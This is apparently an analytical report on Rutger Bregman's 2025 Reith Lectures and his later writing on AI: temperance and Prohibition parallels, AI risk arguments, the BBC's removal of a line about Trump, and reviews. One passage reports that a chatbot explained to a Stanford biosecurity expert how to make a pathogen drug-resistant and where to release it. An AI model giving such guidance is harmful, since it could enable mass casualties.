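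Bregman is right to call the movement bipartisan and to put women and preachers at the front of it. But employers who wanted sober workers also joined, as did Protestants who disliked Catholic immigrants and their saloons. War with Germany in 1917 turned many Americans against brewers with German names. Lisa McGirr's *The War on Alcohol* (2016) describes how the Ku Klux Klan later helped enforce Prohibition, and how enforcement fell hardest on immigrants, the poor and Black Americans. Mark Lawrence Schrad's *Smashing the Liquor Machine* (2021) is much closer to Bregman's account, describing a worldwide progressive movement against businesses that profited from addiction. Both historians have plenty of evidence because the movement included both progressive reformers and people hostile to immigrants, which should worry anyone who hopes to start a similar movement and keep it decent.

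Bregman's article mentions Prohibition but not its repeal. Congress sent the Eighteenth Amendment to the states in December 1917, and they ratified it in January 1919. It took effect a year later and banned making, selling and transporting alcohol, but not drinking it. The Twenty-first Amendment repealed it in December 1933, when the Depression had made the lost jobs and tax revenue look very costly.

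Bootleggers didn't report their sales, so the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), estimated drinking from deaths, arrests for drunkenness and hospital admissions. They concluded that it first fell to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60 to 70 percent. The historian Jack Blocker, in *Did Prohibition Really Work?* (2006), notes that just after repeal Americans still drank less than half as much as before the ban. Deaths from cirrhosis also fell, but much of the decline came before the national ban began in 1920, because many states were already dry and wartime rules limited brewing. Historians still argue about how much the national ban contributed.

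Prohibition did more for public health than is commonly believed, but the United States still repealed it in less than fourteen years. The licences, taxes and age limits that replaced it are still in force, which makes them a better answer to Bregman's question about a "measured response" than the amendment he cites.

### How far AI resembles alcohol

The comparison works best for apps that people can't put down, because their makers, like brewers, earn more from people who overuse them. The Next Web's *Meta says its AI is making you spend more time on Instagram* explains that every extra minute of scrolling gives Meta another slot to sell to advertisers. A company with that incentive won't easily limit compulsive use on its own, and an AI companion that charges by the month would have much the same incentive.

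AI in general differs from alcohol because people also use it to write software, study and diagnose illness. They would lose far more from a ban on AI than from a ban on whisky. Rules would have to target particular uses, and people can often use the same model for both good and bad ones.

International competition also matters more for AI than it did for alcohol. When the United States prohibited alcohol, Canada's distillers gained some customers, but America didn't fall behind in anything that affected its security. A country that gave up advanced AI might well fall behind in that way, and its citizens could still use foreign models over the internet.

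The biggest difference is how much harm one user can do. Alcohol harmed many people who never drank, including the families Bregman describes, but the total harm depended roughly on how much everyone drank, so it fell when drinking fell. With a chatbot's help, one person could make a pathogen that kills people who have never used AI. Prohibition was a public health success even though it left a third of the drinking in place, but a ban on dangerous AI would be a failure if it left a third of the dangerous systems running.

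### Has the public anger turned into a movement?

Some of what Bregman forecast was already happening when he spoke. Brazil restricted phones in schools nationwide in January 2025, and most American states had some similar rule by that autumn. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025, six days before Radio 4 aired the lecture. Governments adopted these measures quickly and with a lot of public support, which fits his idea that people are turning against an addiction industry.

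Opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, bears more directly on the AI race. The research group Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of American projects delayed or blocked amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. In the Quinnipiac poll reported in OODA Loop, 65 percent opposed new data centres in their own communities. Residents often object more to electricity bills, water use and noise than to superhuman machines, but a planning refusal slows a company down whatever their reasons.

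The opposition to AI found in polls doesn't yet amount to a movement like temperance. The Anti-Saloon League won because its supporters would choose a candidate on drink alone. Few voters seem to care that much about AI so far. It ranks 29th of 39 issues in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, although it rose faster than any other issue over the past year.

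If a movement does grow, Bregman's choice of subject may have been shrewd. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans eighteen messages about AI, four at a time, and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. People don't always do what they tell a pollster they would, and some of these researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which already favoured everyday concerns. But the result suggests that a talk about lonely teenagers will recruit more people than one about extinction, and that Bregman should have said more about jobs.

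### *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*

Bregman changed his emphasis a great deal in 2026. He published *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* in May of that year or soon after, since its revenue figures run to that month. The essay's title comes from Al Gore's 2006 film about climate change. Bregman argues that the left now treats AI as the right once treated global warming. "The deniers are us," he writes, and he describes a retreat from one excuse to the next: AI only imitates, then it can't reason, then no serious business uses it, then it's all a bubble.

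Much of the essay argues that AI has become very capable, and he is right. His main evidence is a chart from METR, a research group that measures the longest coding tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. He says this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in early 2026. He doesn't mention that METR's headline measure requires a model to succeed only half the time. The growth is astonishing even by that standard, but it is better evidence of what AI can do than of what it can do reliably.

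Bregman no longer mentions temperance, lonely teenagers or AI companions. At Stanford he worried about machines that tell people what they want to hear, but here he counts an AI therapist that halved patients' symptoms of depression as one of the technology's achievements. He now warns of bioweapons, cyberattacks and concentrated power. He says a chatbot explained to David Relman, a Stanford biosecurity expert, how to make a pathogen resist treatment and where to release it. He also recalls the Japanese cult that killed twelve people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and suggests that a chatbot could now guide such a group through making a virus.

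The cult supports Bregman's argument less well than he suggests. It had trained scientists and a $30 million laboratory, but it still couldn't get hold of Ebola or cause deaths on the scale it wanted. It may have failed because it lacked good advice, which an AI could supply, or because the practical work is very hard even for people with money and training. Bregman assumes the first. His evidence that ChatGPT beat 94 percent of virologists on questions about laboratory procedures supports him to some extent, but answering such questions is easier than growing a virus.

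His argument about power is more original than the rest, though he credits its central idea, the "intelligence curse", to the researchers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. Rulers once needed their subjects' taxes, labour and military service, so they had to offer rights in return. In many oil states, the money comes from oil, so the rulers can ignore the public. If AI does most of the work, its owners may need everyone else as little as those rulers do. Bregman admits that Norway became rich on oil and stayed democratic. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that countries should settle how to tax and share AI wealth before most of it arrives.

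Bregman rejects a moratorium on AI because a data centre stopped in California will go up in Texas, and one stopped in Texas will go up in Abu Dhabi. This is a good argument against one country stopping alone, but a much weaker one against an agreed pause. Instead of a moratorium, he asks for more AI expertise inside governments, on the model of Britain's AI Security Institute, and for treaties like those that limited nuclear weapons. He also wants Europe to build far more computing power. In his essay, he points out that nobody can produce the most advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML, and that democracies together control several such bottlenecks. If they have enough power to enforce a treaty, they may have enough to enforce a pause, and he doesn't say why only the treaty is realistic.

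The demand for computing power also puts him at odds with people he had seemed to support. He now wants fast permits for data centres and "no more NIMBY-ism", meaning no more residents blocking local construction. Those residents come as close as almost anyone to the mass resistance he predicted.

Bregman's utopia used to include a fifteen-hour week and a universal basic income. It now has a zero-hour week and universal basic wealth, which would give every citizen a stake in the machines that do the work. He still thinks people have to win such things for themselves, and recalls that workers won the eight-hour day from the robber barons.

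One reader who commented on the essay accepted the alarm but thought the remedies too slow, since a law can take three years and Bregman says AI's abilities double every three months. Bregman has no real answer to this, and treaties usually take longer than laws. Another reader insisted that a language model is only a probability engine, useful for prototypes and finding errors but not for serious software, and that Bregman, who has never written a line of code, isn't in a position to judge. The point about his expertise is fair, but the comment's description of what AI could do was badly out of date by 2026.

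He may also have picked the wrong audience. He addresses "my fellow progressives in Europe", but the nine-country survey in Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* found that left-wing hostility to AI is more American and British than European. Between 41 and 45 percent of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or didn't know. People can also be hostile to AI without denying that it works. They can oppose it because it works, which was more or less Bregman's own position at Stanford.

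In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (11 November 2026), Bregman says that for years he agreed with critics who called AI a con. In 2024 he laughed at ChatGPT for failing to count the r's in "strawberry". He thought young researchers who devoted their careers to the danger of rogue AI were wasting their talent. He now says that those researchers have been right for ten years and the sceptics wrong. A good record on how fast AI would improve is a reason to take their warnings of catastrophe seriously, but it doesn't prove those warnings right.

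Bregman had apparently stopped being a sceptic, at least in part, before the lectures, since someone who thought AI was a con wouldn't tell an audience about godlike intelligence. The podcast interview from the week after Stanford is further evidence of this. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, he told the host that the death of work might not be such a bad thing, which makes little sense unless he expected machines to do a great deal of it. The episode's description mentions bioweapons, but that is the host's framing and doesn't show that Bregman was already worried about them. He most likely came to believe in AI's power by late 2025, and only in 2026 made its most extreme dangers his main subject and worked out what governments should do about them.

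## How did the press and the public respond?

The lectures caused a row before Radio 4 broadcast any of them, but it had very little to do with AI. It began with an episode of the BBC documentary series *Panorama* about Donald Trump, which aired days before the 2024 presidential election. The programme's makers had spliced parts of the speech he gave on 6 January 2021, before his supporters stormed the US Capitol, so that he seemed to urge them in a single statement to march with him and "fight like hell". According to The Mirror's *Trump v BBC row takes a turn for the worse* (2025), the parts came almost an hour apart, and the makers had cut a passage in which he asked for a peaceful demonstration.

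After a leaked memo drew attention to the edit in November 2025, the BBC's director-general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, both resigned. Trump threatened to sue for $1 billion, and soon for as much as $5 billion. The BBC apologised for the edit but denied that it had defamed him.

### The sentence the BBC cut

Bregman recorded "A Time of Monsters" in October. In mid-November the Daily Mail put the lecture on its front page. The Mail relied on a single anonymous source for its claim that he had called Trump a "monster", according to DutchReview's *Dutch author Rutger Bregman accuses BBC of censorship*. Steven Cheung, the White House communications director, told the Mail that the BBC had commissioned "a rabid anti-Trump individual". The BBC replied that its lecturers come from across the political spectrum, speak for themselves and face questions afterwards. Bregman said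 he spent most of his time attacking his own side.

Paul Staines, who founded the right-wing political blog Guido Fawkes, attended the recording and the dinner afterwards. In The Spectator, he described a BBC executive toasting Bregman for enlightening the British people, and Bregman asking the other guests to help organise and fund his campaign. Staines's best point is that BBC staff helped edit the lecture, which makes it harder for the BBC to distance itself from what Bregman said. He also complains that the BBC gave Bregman a platform the week after Trump decided to sue, but the recording took place before that decision. Staines admits that he lost his nerve and didn't ask a question, although the host had promised to look out for his raised hand.

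The BBC removed one sentence, in which Bregman called Trump "the most openly corrupt president in American history". The Independent's *Author accuses BBC of censorship for removing Trump line from speech* reports that on the Wednesday before the broadcast, the BBC told him US lawyers and senior executives were discussing the line. On the Monday, the BBC told him it would remove the line. In *The BBC censored this sentence. Bloomsbury refused to print it*, Bregman (2026) recalls being told that it would be a shame if the sentence distracted from his beautiful message, but removing it distracted people much more.

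Bregman protested on social media on 25 November, as soon as the lecture aired. He pointed out that the BBC had commissioned the text, put it through the full editorial process and recorded it in front of 500 people. He wrote that he was "genuinely dismayed" by "self-censorship driven by fear", especially because the lecture was about the cowardice of elites, including broadcasters. A spokesperson replied that the BBC had removed one sentence "on legal advice". BBC News' *Historian criticises BBC for removing Trump line from Radio 4 lecture* also left out the sentence for legal reasons, though it reported that Bregman had likened Trump to the Roman emperor Caligula. Two days later, the Guardian reported that the BBC had told its journalists not to quote the sentence.

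Bregman called the sentence "defensible and plausible" and cited a New Yorker investigation into how much money Trump had made from the presidency. The investigation supports "openly corrupt" better than "most", which depends on a comparison with earlier presidents. Bregman made that comparison a year later, writing that the Whiskey Ring fraud of 1875 and the Teapot Dome scandal of the 1920s were laughable next to what Trump was doing.

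The novelist Salman Rushdie called the cut "cowardly" on the podcast *The News Agents*, UnHerd reported, and doubted that the BBC would have made it even five or ten years earlier. He also thought it was stupid, because it helped people who want to bring down public broadcasting. Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of the Guardian, said in the International Bar Association's *President Trump targeting the BBC is a major challenge to media freedom* that the cut showed the chilling effect of legal action like Trump's. In the United States, The New Republic's *Trump Angrily Threatened to Sue BBC. Then Things Took a Darker Turn* concluded that the threats had worked exactly as intended.

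Gibson (2025), in *Truth, Power, and the BBC*, compares the BBC to the institutions in Hannah Arendt's *The Origins of Totalitarianism* that silence themselves before anyone forces them to. But the BBC was giving in to pressure it already faced, since Trump had threatened to sue it and the White House had attacked Bregman.

### Did the law require it?

In *How the BBC censored the line*, the legal commentator David Allen Green (2025) asks whether the supposed "legal reasons" make sense under English media law, which is hard on publishers. Someone who sues for defamation in England has to show serious harm to their reputation, but doesn't have to prove that the words were false. The publisher has to establish a defence, such as truth or honest opinion.

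A judge might treat "corrupt" as a factual accusation that the BBC would have to prove. Bregman's sentence still sounds like an opinion, since nobody can measure how openly corrupt each president has been. The legal risk could explain why the BBC kept "convicted", a matter of public record, and "modern day Caligula", plainly an insult, while removing the sentence between them. The BBC also had reason to be careful because a new broadcast accusing Trump of corruption would have given him another year to sue. English law allows one year, and Law Gazette noted that he had missed that deadline for *Panorama*.

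Still, he would have struggled to show that one more such accusation did him serious harm, and The Independent printed the sentence the same day under the same law. English law probably isn't the whole explanation. Bregman told Baggs and Goodall, in *Censored by the BBC*, that the advice came from American lawyers, and that the BBC said the line wouldn't have been a problem a month earlier. American law protects critics of politicians far better than English law does. Since the Supreme Court's 1964 ruling in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a public official who sues for libel has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was.

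So the lawyers had little reason to fear losing an American case over this sentence. They may have been worrying about the *Panorama* dispute, in which Trump's side could have cited a new attack as proof of the BBC's hostility. If so, the BBC's "legal advice" and Bregman's "fear" are much the same thing. Bregman said that "lawyers don't make decisions, leaders do," and he is right that the lawyers weren't responsible for this one.

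Trump sued the BBC anyway in December 2025, for $10 billion, over *Panorama*, not the lecture. On 10 November 2026 a federal judge in Florida, Jeffrey Kuntz, let the defamation claim go ahead without ruling on its merits and dismissed a second claim under the state's unfair business practices law, according to the Associated Press' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026). Cutting the sentence from the lecture didn't keep the BBC out of court, though nobody can tell whether broadcasting it would have made things worse.

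Bregman also lost a publisher over the sentence. He says Bloomsbury refused to print the lectures uncensored because it too was afraid of Trump. Crown in the United States and Pan Macmillan in Britain are publishing them in full with a new closing chapter. The British edition has the banned words on its cover.

### Reviews of the lectures

Goldman attacked the history, but other reviewers mostly liked the message and found the argument thin. Richard Murphy, an accountant who campaigns on tax, wrote on his blog Tax Research UK that the first lecture was well worth his time but had a "massive economic hole" in the middle. His complaint is fair, because Bregman blames culture for sending graduates into finance and consultancy, while an economist would first ask why those firms can pay so much more than a hospital or a laboratory. But Murphy wrote before the third lecture, which covered basic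 income and fairer taxes, so his criticism fits the first lecture better than the whole series.

Murphy's readers were divided. One called the Liverpool lecture "a massive disappointment" and thought the audience had rightly torn it apart. Another quoted a claim Bregman made in discussion about the Dutch resistance to the Nazis, that the best predictor of whether people joined was whether somebody had asked them, and that 94 percent of those asked said yes. That figure may be less encouraging for anyone starting a movement than it looks, because asking the wrong person could be fatal, so resisters presumably asked people they already expected to agree.

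The religious press took Bregman's moral language seriously. Lynch reported in the Church Times that Bregman, when asked how the abolitionists' gods had moved them, answered that "we all have a God-shaped hole in our hearts." In *A modest proposal for 2026*, written for Independent Catholic News, Ian Linden admired Bregman's storytelling and thought his hopefulness timely, but on reflection found little new thinking in the lectures and no coherent account of the common good. He was surprised that Bregman discussed the Fabians but not *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 letter in which Pope Leo XIII took up workers' rights. He was also surprised that Bregman never mentioned Alasdair MacIntyre, the Catholic philosopher whose *After Virtue* revived the ethics of character.

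The passage Linden quotes from MacIntyre is a good answer to Bregman, though a lecturer can't mention everybody and a Catholic reviewer will naturally notice when Catholic thinkers are left out. MacIntyre argues that parents can give their children what they owe them only if they have the money to house and feed them and the time to play with them. This connects personal virtue to wages and working hours, which is roughly the link Murphy couldn't find in the first lecture.

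Radio 4's ethics programme *The Moral Maze* also debated Bregman's call on 26 November, the day after the first lecture. Michael Buerk chaired the episode, which is listed as the BBC's *Politics* (2025). The panel in the BBC's *Moral Maze debate* included Matthew Taylor, a former adviser to Tony Blair, and James Orr, a conservative philosopher of religion. The witnesses ranged from the conservative commentator Tim Montgomerie to the left-wing journalist Paul Mason. They debated which values underlie the left and the right, and whether any part of the political spectrum has the greatest claim to morality. This was an odd question, since Bregman had just said that the contest between left and right didn't interest him. But it did take up Hassaid's objection from the London audience, since people on both sides of politics think morality is with them.

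### Responses to the technology lecture

"Fighting for Humanity in the Age of the Machine" got a friendlier reception. Neil Mackay, writing in Herald Scotland, found the idea of a new temperance movement "startling, and convincing" and wanted 2026 to be Big Tech's year of reckoning. He thought Bregman could have listed many more harms, such as foreign interference in elections, disinformation, misogyny and AI "slop", meaning mass-produced junk content. Most of these are complaints about social media, so Mackay evidently, and reasonably, took the lecture to be more about platforms than about superhuman machines.

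In a much fuller reply for UnHerd, the cultural researcher Louis Elton (2026) mentions a proposal that Bregman left out of his newspaper article, "dopamine taxes" on advertising revenue, modelled on alcohol taxes. So the lecture did contain at least one definite policy, although it targets the attention business and not the race to build more powerful AI. Elton doubts that governments will act in time, because they are counting on the same companies for economic growth. He cites the British government's partnership with Alphabet, Google's parent company, on clean energy research and public services. He argues that the state can't do much about YouTube addiction if it needs Google.

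Elton would rather change social norms, as the British temperance movement did. In 1832 Joseph Livesey, a Preston cheesemonger, and six other men signed a pledge to give up alcohol altogether. The Band of Hope, founded in 1847, asked children to make the same promise and had enrolled three million by 1897. Drinking peaked in 1876, and in 1931 a Royal Commission declared that drunkenness had gone out of fashion. Elton wants parents to make similar pacts about phones, and everyone else to scold friends who stare at screens over dinner.

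Elton gives the law too little credit. Much of the fall in British drinking came during the First World War, when the government cut pub hours, raised duties and made brewers weaken their beer. He is more useful on how angry the public really is. British sales of Nokia's basic phones rose only from 400,000 to 450,000 in 2024, in a country where nearly everybody has a smartphone, which suggests that most of the public has not yet been roused.

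The campaign Elton most admires is Smartphone Free Childhood, whose supporters promise not to give their children smartphones before 14 or social media before 16. He says more than 300,000 parents have joined. In *The Reith Lectures on moral change*, the group recommends Bregman to its members as hopeful and "full of parallels" with its own work. But it recommends the lecture on abolition first, then adds that the one on technology is also worth hearing. Its members hardly need persuading about phones, and a story about ordinary people winning is probably more useful to them.

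CBC's title for its January rebroadcast is clearer about limiting AI than Bregman was. The newspapers that ran his article also helped spread his argument, but that was more publicity than a response, since he wrote the article himself.

None of these responses came from an AI researcher, a technology company or a defender of the industry. The Corporations and Society Initiative, which co-hosted the lecture in Silicon Valley, published an admiring account that includes no response from the companies Bregman was warning. A defender of those companies could have challenged him on whether social media causes teenage depression, and a safety researcher could have asked why he spent so little time on how people might lose control of AI. Mackay and Elton, who already shared his dislike of phones, asked neither question.

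The sentence about Trump got far more coverage. At least ten news outlets in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States reported the cut, among them Dutch News in *Dutch writer Rutger Bregman says BBC censored lecture on Trump* (2025), The Daily Beast and the progressive site Common Dreams. The right-wing channel GB News also reported it, in McCaffrey's *BBC edits flagship lecture on Donald Trump after White House backlash* (2025). The only substantial articles responding to the technology lecture are Mackay's and Elton's. Bregman told Baggs and Goodall that censoring something only gets it more attention. But most of that attention went to Trump, and Radio 4 aired the lecture on AI three weeks later without censoring it.
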